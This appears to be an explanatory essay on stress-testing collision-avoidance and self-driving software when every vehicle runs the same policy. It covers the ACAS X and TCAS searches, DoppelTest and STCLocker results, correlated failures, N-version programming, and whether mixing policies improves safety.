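The dynamic solver is a reasonable test of how the network handles an aircraft that doesn't behave like a copy of it. Some tests also include aircraft that have lost communication and hold their speed, which is a more ordinary kind of uncooperative behavior. But if a conflict involves a hostile aircraft, testers still have to work out whether the network could have avoided the conflict.

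The static solver uses no opponent. Every aircraft carries the system under test, and the solver varies only the minimum airspeed and, in some tests, the maximum, with the same limits for all aircraft. It chooses a minimum between 156 and 280 knots and a maximum between 300 and 346, which leaves the aircraft a range of 20 to 190 knots in which to adjust their speed. The network can keep aircraft apart only by changing their speed, so narrowing the range weakens every copy at the same time.

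The static solver uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits tests that take a long time to run. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and predicts the number of failures for each untried setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the setting with the highest value of

- predicted failures + k × uncertainty

Raising k shifts the search from settings that already look bad toward those where the model's predictions are still uncertain. A third, hybrid solver chooses the minimum speed and the number of hostile aircraft before each test, then flies those aircraft.

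Guo and colleagues describe earlier AST work as limited to one system under test at a time, but that doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' experiments, in which every aircraft carried ACAS X. MAHAST differs more clearly from the earlier work in that it looks for many failures without estimating how likely they are. Even its static solver doesn't assign a probability to a minimum speed of 280 knots, so engineers can use MAHAST to find a weakness shared by all the copies, but not to judge how much that weakness matters.

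### The same driver in every car

When a driverless car collides with a scripted one in a test, the scripted car may be at fault, in which case the tester hasn't found a bug. Huai, Chen and colleagues avoid this in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* by letting the tested software drive every car. Their tool, DoppelTest, runs several copies of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a map of a real street in Sunnyvale, California. When two cars collide, at least one must have broken a traffic rule or made a poor decision. Since both run Apollo, the fault lies in Apollo whichever car caused the collision.

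The search sets the number of cars and where each one starts, where it is going and when it sets off, but doesn't control how any of them drive. It also sets the timing of the traffic lights and the routes of any pedestrians. The tool prevents two crossing lanes from having a green light at the same time, so Apollo's failures can't be attributed to conflicting green lights.

DoppelTest uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of scenarios, changes or recombines them, and carries the best ones into the next round. It scores each scenario on four measures: how close a car comes to another road user, how many different decisions the cars make, how many routes cross, and how many violations occur. The first three help guide the search before any violation has occurred, much as the miss distance does in AST. The tool takes about 47 seconds on average to create, run and check a 30-second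 scenario, so a billion random scenarios would take about 1,500 years.

The argument about fault doesn't apply to pedestrians. They follow their routes at a fixed speed and ignore traffic, so they can walk into a slowly moving car that has the right of way. Because of this, Huai and colleagues checked each violation by hand.

By this argument, a failure can also be attributed to the software without necessarily being attributed to one faulty car. If two copies collide because they mirrored each other, the developers may have to change how the copies coordinate instead of correcting a single bad decision.

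DoppelTest would not detect a pure deadlock, however, because it checks only for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and failures to plan a route. Two cars that wait for each other until the 30 seconds are over do none of these things, so the tester would have to add lack of progress to the list of failures. The same is true of AST, which finds only the kind of event that the tester has defined.

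DoppelTest relies on building scenarios from ordinary elements, such as cars that set off at certain times for certain places, instead of calculating how likely each scenario is. This works well for finding bugs, but it doesn't show developers which ones passengers are most likely to encounter.

### What should a shared fault cost?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) ranks failures by likelihood, so its ranking depends on the probabilities that the tester supplies. When vehicles run copies of the same software, the hardest probabilities to get right are those of faults that affect several vehicles at once.

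Suppose each of two collision avoidance units has a 0.01 probability of failing to detect the other aircraft at all. A simulator that samples the two failures independently gives a probability of 0.0001 that both units fail. If nearly all the failures come from one cause that affects both units at once, such as radio interference, the true probability is close to 0.01.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let c be the probability of a shared event that blinds both units, and q the probability that a unit misses for reasons of its own when there is no such event. The probability that both miss is

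- c + (1 − c) × q²

The table keeps each unit's total probability of a miss at 0.01 and changes only how much of it comes from the shared event.

| Share of a unit's misses that come from the shared event | Probability that both units miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.0050 |
| All | 0.0100 |

Suppose that the same two aircraft could also have an NMAC because of an unusual manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0005. A search that assumes independent misses will rank the manoeuvre as five times as likely as the joint miss. But if only a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the joint miss is about twice as likely as the manoeuvre. The search would then return the less likely failure first, and testers who looked only at the top of the list might never see the shared fault.

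The error grows when a fault lasts for several seconds. If both units have to miss for five seconds and the simulator draws a new miss for each unit every second, the probability is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. If interference that makes both units miss begins with a probability of 0.01 and continues from each second to the next with a probability of 0.9, the probability that it lasts five seconds is about 0.007. A search that uses the first probability would almost never choose this failure, even though ordinary interference can last that long.

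Testers can correct this without changing the search algorithm. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent between steps, but they don't assume independence between aircraft. A simulator can draw interference once per step, apply it to every unit it would reach, and count its probability once. To make the interference last, the tester can record its presence in the situation s, so that it becomes likely in the next second too.

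When air traffic control is handling two aircraft, its instructions affect both, so their movements aren't independent. Katz and colleagues describe encounter models that generate such flight paths together, and Lee and colleagues used one for their two-aircraft tests. For aircraft flying by sight without coordinated instructions, it is appropriate to draw each path separately.

Sensor faults are harder to model because testers need to know how often several units fail together, and such failures are rare. If testers set the correlation so high that every simulated missed detection affects both units, the search will never find an encounter in which one aircraft manoeuvres and the other has not detected it.

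Lee and colleagues' tests couldn't have found a joint miss, because the sensors in them were perfect. DoppelTest has the same limitation. It skips Apollo's perception software and gives each car the exact positions of the others, so a copy can misjudge what another car will do next but can't fail to detect it.

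## What have these searches found, and how far can the results be trusted?

Stress tests with the same software on every vehicle have found near mid-air collisions, crashes and deadlocks, many of which random testing missed. Each failure is good evidence that the software can fail that way, at least in the simulator, but the number of failures found is much weaker evidence of how often they would happen in real traffic.

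### Near collisions between two copies

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches, each from a different starting situation, on pairs of aircraft that both carried a prototype of ACAS X. They found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of these searches and in 25 of another 100 that involved three aircraft.

These are success rates for searches, not accident rates. Each two-aircraft search simulates its encounter 2,000 times and succeeds if a single run ends in an NMAC. Suppose that an NMAC happens in one run in 10,000. Even 2,000 purely random runs would then include at least one NMAC about 18% of the time:

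- 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.18

A guided search can reach the same success rate when NMACs are much rarer than that. Lee and colleagues also drew starting positions from situations already likely to lead to an NMAC.

The two results also do not show that three aircraft are more dangerous than two. The three-aircraft searches had only 1,000 runs each and started from an artificial arrangement instead of a model based on radar data. With 100 searches of each kind, the difference between 18 and 25 could easily be due to chance.

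In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. Suppose an aircraft is 60 feet above a level intruder and descending at 1,200 feet per minute when its pilot receives an advisory to climb. During the five-second delay it descends 100 feet, so the pilot starts the climb from 40 feet below the intruder and flies up towards it. ACAS X can reverse the advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to respond. In the example that Lee and colleagues describe most fully, the reversal came too late and the NMAC happened 36 seconds into the encounter.

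A crossing like this usually doesn't cause a failure by itself, because the designers of ACAS X allowed for slow pilots. In that example, the two aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time, and the first had changed its vertical speed twice before the advisory. The five-second delay was the last period in which the search could influence the aircraft's height before the pilot began to obey, so it isn't surprising that failures cluster there.

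Other failures involved more extreme flying. One aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Some pilots flew the opposite way to their advisory during the delay before obeying it, although ACAS X resolved most such encounters. In other failures, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other.

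Lee and colleagues reply that pilots rarely fly like this, and that sudden manoeuvres are probably even rarer than in their model. A real crew first gets a traffic advisory warning that another aircraft is close, but the simulated pilots don't react to these advisories. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

Sudden manoeuvres like these can cause an NMAC even when only one aircraft runs the software. The three-aircraft searches found a failure that depends much more on every aircraft running the same rules.

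### Three aircraft, all in the middle

In some of the three-aircraft NMACs, ACAS X issued instructions to all three pilots to hold the same vertical rate. The pilots complied, so the aircraft kept converging without gaining vertical separation. In one example, the NMAC occurred after 38 seconds.

The cause is that the coordination messages work in pairs. For each pair of aircraft, they settle which one passes above and which below. Three aircraft, A, B and C, form three pairs, so there are eight possible assignments:

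| Above in pair A–B | Above in pair B–C | Above in pair A–C | Order from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A, B, C |
| A | C | A | A, C, B |
| A | C | C | C, A, B |
| B | B | A | B, A, C |
| B | B | C | B, C, A |
| B | C | C | C, B, A |
| A | B | C | None (circular) |
| B | C | A | None (circular) |

In the first six rows, one aircraft is on top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. The middle aircraft receives "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other, so it stays level while the others climb or descend. This rule is sensible as long as only one aircraft is in the middle.

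In the last two rows, all of them are. A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A, or the other way round. Each aircraft receives both messages and holds its vertical rate, leaving the others to move. Each pair's agreement is workable on its own, but no set of heights can satisfy all three at once.

If each pair decided by tossing a coin, a quarter of these encounters would be circular. Real encounters should produce far fewer, because three pairs that all decide by the same heights always produce a consistent order. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Deciding by Mode S address also produces a consistent order. For example, if all three aircraft choose to climb and the one with the lower address keeps its choice in every pair, the aircraft with the lowest address ends up on top and the one with the highest ends up at the bottom.

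A circle can arise when the pairs decide for different reasons or at different moments. Suppose all three aircraft are at nearly the same height, and small differences between their paths lead A to go above B and B to go above C. A and C then detect each other at the same moment and both choose to climb. C keeps its choice because it has the lower address, so C goes above A, which completes the circle.

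These tests probably produced such circles more often than ordinary traffic would, because all three aircraft started out approaching one point from equal angles. Lee and colleagues call the failure very rare but important. Under their model, the example has a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the two-aircraft crossing described above. These densities don't show that the circle is the more likely accident, because neither includes the chance of the aircraft getting into their starting positions.

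The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about the problem, which can arise whenever a system coordinates several aircraft in pairs. The TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it at the time, but neither seems to have published a confirmed repair, so it's unclear whether current units can still fail this way. A single ranking of all three aircraft, by height or address, could never be circular, but every aircraft would have to use the same ranking. An address ranking might also send aircraft through each other's altitudes unnecessarily.

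### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues also ran their side-by-side comparison from 2,700 starting situations, looking for NMACs that happen with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They then ran another 2,700 searches with the systems' roles reversed. They kept the ten best paths from each search, which gave 27,000 paths per set. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 paths in the first set, and TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39 in the second.

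The 28 ACAS X failures came from only 10 starting situations, while the 39 TCAS failures came from 22. The number of starting situations is probably the better measure, because several paths from the same one may be variants of a single failure. If both systems were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The comparison leaves out every encounter in which both systems fail.

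Random simulations provide stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues cite FAA results in which ACAS X had about 20% fewer NMACs than TCAS 7.1 in a set of six million encounters, and 17% fewer in a set of 75 million. The difference was largest in SA01, a set of 100,000 encounters named after a weakness of older TCAS versions, their failure to reverse some advisories in time. The NMAC probability in that set was 4.1% with TCAS and 1.9% with ACAS X. Both figures are high because the encounters are especially difficult. In a separate set, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals.

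Individual failures show where each system is weak. In one encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they couldn't do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, neither crew received an advisory and there was no near mid-air collision. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending this fast.

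TCAS's most instructive failure is a triple crossing. Two aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same height, and the encounter goes wrong step by step:

1. TCAS issues opposite advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude. Suppose A's is to climb and B's is to descend.
2. By the time the pilots react, A is below B, so obeying the advisories brings the aircraft closer together.
3. TCAS reverses both advisories. The pilots need three seconds to respond, and in that time the aircraft cross again, which puts A on top.
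4. The pilots obey the reversal, so A descends and B climbs. The aircraft cross a third time and have an NMAC.

The coordination messages worked, since the two advisories were always opposite. But each pair of advisories suited positions that had changed by the time the pilots acted. Lee and colleagues suspect that TCAS's tracking contributed. One aircraft changed its vertical speed just before the first advisories, and TCAS tracks such changes less accurately and with more delay than ACAS X. In the same encounter, ACAS X alerted slightly earlier, issued advisories to cross, and did not change them.

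The simulated pilots are also effectively copies, since they all react after identical delays. This may make the triple crossing easier to produce. If one pilot reacted a second or two sooner, the aircraft might separate in time, although different delays could equally cause a collision in another encounter.

### Adding sensor errors and less obedient pilots

Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obey. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) relaxed both assumptions in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*. They simulated the same encounter 10,000 times with random errors, rather than searching for failures. In this encounter, two aircraft carrying the same system flew level on crossing paths and would have collided without an advisory. Each row of the table adds a source of variation to the one above it.

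| Conditions | TCAS: mean vertical separation | TCAS: NMACs | ACAS X: mean vertical separation | ACAS X: NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, standard pilots (one run) | 900 ft | None | 1,200 ft | None |
| Sensor errors | 783 ft | None | 1,061 ft | None |
| Pilots also vary in delay and strength of response | 867 ft | None | 1,146 ft | None |
| Pilots also ignore one advisory in five | 963 ft | 0.58% | 1,054 ft | 1.14% |

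With perfect sensors, TCAS directed the first aircraft to descend and the second to climb. With sensor errors, it gave the opposite advisories in about half the runs, because small altitude errors determined which aircraft seemed to be higher. A test without sensor errors therefore shows only one of two quite different encounters. However, ordinary sensor errors didn't cause any NMACs here, and NMACs occurred only when pilots could ignore advisories.

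ACAS X then had about twice as many NMACs as TCAS, the reverse of the overall comparison. This is a single encounter, and Stroeve and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from it. But it shows that the ranking of two systems can depend on what the tester assumes about pilots. The assumption that pilots ignore one advisory in five may even be optimistic. A statistical model that Stroeve and colleagues cite, based on a large set of recorded advisories, estimates the overall probability that a pilot responds at only 56%.

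In another paper, Stroeve writes that validation studies of collision avoidance systems have considered sensor errors and pilot variability only to a limited extent. Lee and colleagues say they may add randomness to their sensors and pilots in future tests.

Random errors alone wouldn't reveal every shared fault. Stroeve and colleagues simulate sensors in normal working order, so their tests couldn't have found a case like the false alerts near Washington either. They leave sensor failures to a separate part of the safety assessment. Engineers usually analyze those failures with a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

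### A neural network flying every aircraft

Guo and colleagues tested a neural network that keeps airliners apart by changing their speeds. They counted the aircraft that had a conflict, meaning a loss of safe separation but not necessarily a crash. Some conflicts were between two copies of the network, even when an opponent flew some of the aircraft. The table gives averages over 200 tests for the trained opponent and for one that changes speed at random.

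| Hostile aircraft | All failed aircraft, trained opponent | Failed in conflicts between two copies, trained opponent | Failed in conflicts between two copies, random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Since a conflict involves two aircraft, 0.34 failed aircraft per test means roughly one conflict between copies in every six tests. Guo and colleagues think the hostile aircraft can push the others into conflicts with each other. This is plausible, because an aircraft that slows down to avoid a hostile one may get in the way of the copy behind it. The evidence is mixed. With five hostile aircraft, random speed changes caused more of these conflicts than the trained opponent did, but the trained opponent caused more in 11 of the 15 combinations tested, some of which included aircraft that had lost communication.

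The tests without an opponent, which vary only the speed limits, are more informative about copies. When the search could vary the minimum speed, the worst setting it found produced an average of 1.60 failed aircraft per 30, compared with 1.00 for random settings. When it could also vary the maximum speed, the worst setting it found averaged 5.40 failures, compared with 2.60 for random settings.

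At its worst setting, the network did about as badly with no hostile aircraft as with five. This comparison tends to make the network look a little worse than it is, because 5.40 is the highest of several noisy test results and so is likely to be an overestimate. The narrowest speed range available to the search would also leave any such system little room to change speed.

### The same software in every car

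In 240 hours of testing Apollo with DoppelTest, Huai and colleagues found 165 scenarios with a collision or another violation. They attributed 123 of these to Apollo and the other 42 to pedestrians who walked into a car.

The 123 violations came from eight kinds of bug. In the most common, which accounted for 41 violations, Apollo reacted too late when another vehicle changed direction. Of the 123 violations, 83 were collisions. The other 40 could have happened with no other vehicle around. In 33 of these, a car slowed down at a stop sign without fully stopping, and the rest were red-light violations and route-planning failures.

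For comparison, Huai and colleagues spent the same time testing one Apollo car among scripted vehicles that moved at constant speed and ignored everything around them. None of the 1,109 resulting collisions was Apollo's fault, and in 1,097 of them a scripted vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind. Filling the road with copies produces more useful crashes, but vehicles that never brake are about the weakest baseline available.

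One of the most complicated collisions involved three cars running the same policy. Car 1 had stopped. Car 2 pulled into the opposite lane to pass it, met car 3 coming the other way, and stopped on the centre line to give way. Car 3 tried to go round car 2 by using the other lane, but car 1 was there, so car 3 stopped on the centre line too. Since car 3 was no longer moving, car 2 started to return to its own lane. By then car 1 was driving along that lane at 10 metres per second, and car 2 hit it.

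This resembles the deadlocks and oscillations of identical robots. Car 2 stopped only to let car 3 through, but car 3 treated it as a parked vehicle. Huai and colleagues suggest that Apollo should check more carefully for traffic in the lane it is about to enter. Apollo's developers accepted their fix for one of the eight kinds of bug.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, which DoppelTest doesn't look for. It changes routes and starting times so that the cars reach the same spot together. It counts one car as waiting for another if the first has stood still for five seconds and their predicted paths conflict. If the waiting forms a circle, such as A waiting for B and B for A, the tool flags a possible deadlock, and people then check the recording.

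The searches tested two driving systems. Roach is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, while OpenCDA uses written rules and lets the cars communicate. Each search had two hours at each of four sites: a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The table gives totals for the four sites, averaged over five repetitions.

| Driving system | Deadlocks | Random search | DoppelTest's search | STCLocker |
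|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Flagged | 7.6 | 6.2 | 65.4 |
| Roach | Confirmed by people | 5.4 | 5.0 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Flagged | 38.0 | 52.6 | 122.8 |
| OpenCDA | Confirmed by people | 21.8 | 29.2 | 48.2 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the flagged cases, of which STCLocker found more than three times as many as DoppelTest. The confirmed cases are better evidence. With Roach, STCLocker found about nine times as many of these as either alternative, but with OpenCDA it found only about 1.7 times as many as DoppelTest.

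The check also weakens their conclusion that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA. They based it on the number of flagged cases, 65.4 for Roach against 122.8 for OpenCDA, but STCLocker's confirmed totals for the two are almost equal. Random testing does favour Roach. Each random scenario took about 57 seconds, so a random search ran roughly 500 at the four sites, and about 1% ended in a confirmed deadlock with Roach and about 4% with OpenCDA. These percentages are closer to a failure rate than the guided results are, although real cars don't choose their routes and departure times at random.

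OpenCDA's deadlocks show that communication doesn't help much if the cars have no reliable rule for who goes first. In one deadlock, a car on a motorway slowed down to join a group behind another car, while the car at the front of the group slowed down to avoid the joining car, so both ended up waiting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's cooperation rules are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make their decisions.

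Tests like these are still unusual. *STCLocker* describes DoppelTest as the only existing publicly available tool that could test several self-driving cars together. *Drivora* (2026), which presents a common platform for driving tests, describes existing test runs as limited to one car under test and one scenario at a time.

### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no NMAC in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft searches. They say that in each of these cases, either no NMAC was possible from the starting conditions or the search missed one.

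When no failure is found, random simulation is more informative than a guided search. If 10,000 random runs produce no NMAC, as in some of Stroeve and colleagues' tests, the probability of an NMAC in that simulated encounter is almost certainly below about 3 in 10,000. A guided search is better at finding rare failures, but its runs aren't a random sample, so they don't support this calculation.

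The result also depends on the search algorithm. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* reports that a newer learning algorithm did significantly better than tree search on a prototype system for small drones. In that test, a near collision meant coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues used tree search, so a newer algorithm might well find NMACs from some of the 82 starts.

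Mathematical proof can rule out a failure, but only within a model. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that such methods have trouble with a system as large as the whole of ACAS X. Researchers have therefore mostly applied them to its core components, using simplified models of aircraft and pilots. The FAA used stress testing alongside these methods, and the searches contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

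A failure that a search finds may also depend on the simulator. In 2020, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* compared tests of a driver assistance system on the same scenarios in two commercial-grade simulators. The safety violations differed notably, as did the movements of the cars and pedestrians. The paper recommends using more than one simulator, which seems just as sensible for tests with many copies of one policy.

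Driving software can behave differently even when the same scenario runs twice in the same simulator. Lee and colleagues avoid this by replaying the same random seeds, but Huai and colleagues list it as a threat to their DoppelTest results. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since partly solved the problem by extracting the inputs to the planning software and testing that part separately. This reliably reproduced 658 collision failures from full simulations and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%.

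The most serious gap for fleets of copies is that DoppelTest and STCLocker both leave out perception errors. Cheng and colleagues say that including these errors in STCLocker would make it harder to judge the cars' decisions. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of deadlock, but it means neither tool can find a crash caused by a perception error that every car shares.

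## Would a mix of different policies be safer?

A perception error in one company's cars would do less harm if the cars around them ran different software. Mixing policies mainly changes how many vehicles fail at once. It doesn't reduce the average number of failures unless the added policies are better than the old one.

### The same average in larger lumps

Suppose that each of n vehicles fails with probability p on any given day. The expected number of failures is n × p, whether or not the failures are related. The spread around that average is another matter. If r is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the variance is

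- n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Each vehicle adds p × (1 − p) to the variance, plus r × p × (1 − p) for each of the other n − 1 vehicles. The table uses 1,000 vehicles and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Correlation r | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 |

With independent faults, about 37% of days pass without a failure, and five or more vehicles fail on fewer than four days in a thousand. If all thousand vehicles share a single fault, no vehicle fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail on the remaining day. Even a correlation of 0.01 between vehicles triples the standard deviation of the number of failures per day, although any given pair would fail on the same day only about once in 250 years.

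Whether clustered failures are worse than scattered ones depends on the kind of harm. A thousand scraped bumpers cost about the same to repair whether they happen in one day or over three years, but a thousand cars stranded at once block each other and everyone else. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, one fully shared fault does about 500 times as much expected harm as independent faults that cause the same number of failures on average.

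If half the fleet runs one policy and half runs another, each with its own fully shared fault, 500 cars fail about once every 500 days, and all 1,000 fail together only about once in a million days. With ten policies, 100 cars fail about every 100 days.

Mixing policies helps less when two vehicles meet and a crash requires both to fail. In a fleet split evenly between two policies, half of random meetings are still between copies of the same policy, so the probability that both fail falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If one company runs 90% of the cars, 82% of meetings are between copies, so the other company's cars make little difference.

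### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The reasoning so far assumes that different policies have unrelated faults. Software engineers have tested that assumption in N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. If three versions fail independently, each in one case per 1,000, the majority is wrong in about three cases per million.

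Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence predicts, and eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

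Their counts also show what would happen if two vehicles ran these programs on the same input:

| What the two vehicles run | Joint failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| The same version | About 700 |
| Two different versions | About 13 |
| Two different versions, if failures were independent | About 0.4 |

These are averages over all the versions. Using two different versions cut joint failures more than 50-fold, but multiplying the two failure probabilities would have underestimated the remaining risk more than 30-fold.

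Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Averaging over all inputs gives:

- probability that one version fails = average of θ
- probability that two versions both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails once in 1,000 cases, and two versions fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times the independent rate. This can happen even if the teams don't copy each other. For driving software, the badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix might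 be one of these hard inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other, and in the best case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A car that relies on cameras and one that relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may fail together less often than two camera-based cars from different companies, because low sun dazzles a camera but affects lidar much less.

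*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, published in 1991, repeated the exercise with 20 versions of an aerospace program written by programmers from four universities. Many of the failures coincided again. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can settle whether versions fail independently in the most reliable systems. If two versions fail together once in a billion hours, a single test rig would have to run for about 114,000 years on average before it happened.

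The usual practical objection to N-version programming is that N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. The expense matters less where separate versions already exist, as computer scientist John Regehr pointed out about the dozens of separately written C compilers. Rival robotaxi companies have also written their software separately. Language models have made new versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with this. However, versions written by the same model may share many mistakes.

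### Two collision avoidance systems with the same weak points

TCAS and ACAS X are a good test of diversity in practice, because TCAS relies on hand-written rules and ACAS X on an optimised table. In *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) worsened the simulated pilots and sensors one setting at a time. Both systems were most sensitive to how likely the pilot is to respond to the first advisory, how long the response takes, and how far the altimeter is off. However, the angle between the flight paths had a significant effect on near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with TCAS, but little or none with ACAS Xa.

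Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, likewise found that pilot performance matters much more than which of the two systems the aircraft carry. Both systems have difficulty when a pilot responds slowly or an altimeter is bad.

Whether a mix is safer also depends on which part of the system differs. The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL wrote the ACAS Xa logic twice, in two programming languages, and both programs passed the official tests. A second program can expose a coding mistake in the first, but both would reproduce a flaw in the standard, such as agreements between pairs of aircraft that can form a circle among three.

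Manufacturers have more freedom in the part that tracks other aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) mentions two recent tracking and surveillance bugs in TCAS units that took more than a year to detect and correct. A bug of this kind may affect only one manufacturer's units.

### Mixing TCAS and ACAS X

The argument against mixing policies is that vehicles can't coordinate without shared conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. European planners therefore wanted one aircraft using TCAS and another using ACAS Xa to do no worse together than two aircraft using TCAS.

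EUROCONTROL compared pairs of aircraft using TCAS, pairs using ACAS Xa and mixed pairs in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, based on radar data from nine countries. When both pilots followed their advisories and the sensors were free of noise, the risk ratio was below 0.2% for all three types of pair, with no statistically significant difference between them over all altitudes.

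However, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, both mixed pairs and pairs of ACAS Xa did significantly worse than pairs of TCAS. EUROCONTROL traced this to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after the other. ACAS Xa sometimes ordered a level-off that crossed the other aircraft's altitude and left the two aircraft much closer together. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, this happened only if the ACAS Xa aircraft was the master, the one with the lower address.

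The problem therefore comes more from ACAS Xa itself than from the mixture. It is also small compared with the benefit of ACAS Xa when one pilot ignores the advisories, a reduction in risk of up to 47%.

The results for encounters among three aircraft are less reassuring. Asmar simulated about 1.4 million of these encounters with an early version of ACAS X. The table lists the aircraft with the lowest address first, and its last column counts only NMACs that would not have happened without the systems.

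| Systems on the three aircraft | Risk ratio | Part caused by the systems |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, ACAS X, ACAS X | 8.22% | 0.17% |
| TCAS, TCAS, TCAS | 8.92% | 0.37% |
| TCAS, ACAS X, ACAS X | 8.44% | 0.33% |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, TCAS | 8.60% | 0.52% |
| ACAS X, TCAS, ACAS X | 8.74% | 0.65% |
| TCAS, ACAS X, TCAS | 8.69% | 0.44% |
| ACAS X, TCAS, TCAS | 8.73% | 0.50% |
| TCAS, TCAS, ACAS X | 8.84% | 0.60% |

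Every mixed trio had a total risk between those of the two uniform trios, and Asmar concluded that each additional ACAS X aircraft improves safety overall. But five of the six mixed trios caused more NMACs than either uniform trio. The worst one caused almost four times as many as three copies of ACAS X did.

A difference in how the systems handle two intruders may contribute. TCAS tends to treat them as one large obstacle and go around both, while ACAS X is more likely to level off between them. Each approach is reasonable, but an aircraft that levels off in the middle relies on the aircraft above and below it to move away.

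Mixing systems did not improve safety in these simulations. If TCAS and ACAS X made up for each other's mistakes, mixed groups should do better than both kinds of uniform group, but Asmar's mixed pairs averaged a risk ratio of about 0.23%, against 0.22% for the uniform pairs. However, the simulations don't include an event that leaves every copy of one system unable to detect other aircraft, so they measure the drawbacks of mixing much better than its main benefit.

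That drawback is small because TCAS and ACAS X use the same messages and the same address rule. Robotaxi companies could similarly use different software to recognise a tow truck but a common rule for who goes first. They would have to agree on the rule, and a car would still need a way to tell which other vehicles follow it.

### Policies that learn to drive among copies

In self-play, developers train a policy entirely among copies of itself. Every car in the simulator runs the same neural network, which earns reward for progress and loses it for collisions and traffic violations. The training program uses the experience of all the cars to update the network, which they all then use.

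Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The policy then averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

Self-play avoids the mistake of treating every other vehicle as passive. If two copies keep swerving back and forth, both lose reward, so training discourages it. But the policy may rely on behavior that only copies share. Asmar's repeated recomputation of the ACAS X table, which resembled self-play on a small scale, made the system slightly safer among copies but worse against aircraft without a collision-avoidance system.

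Clearer evidence of this comes from a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that agents trained by self-play cooperated well with copies of themselves but much less well with people.

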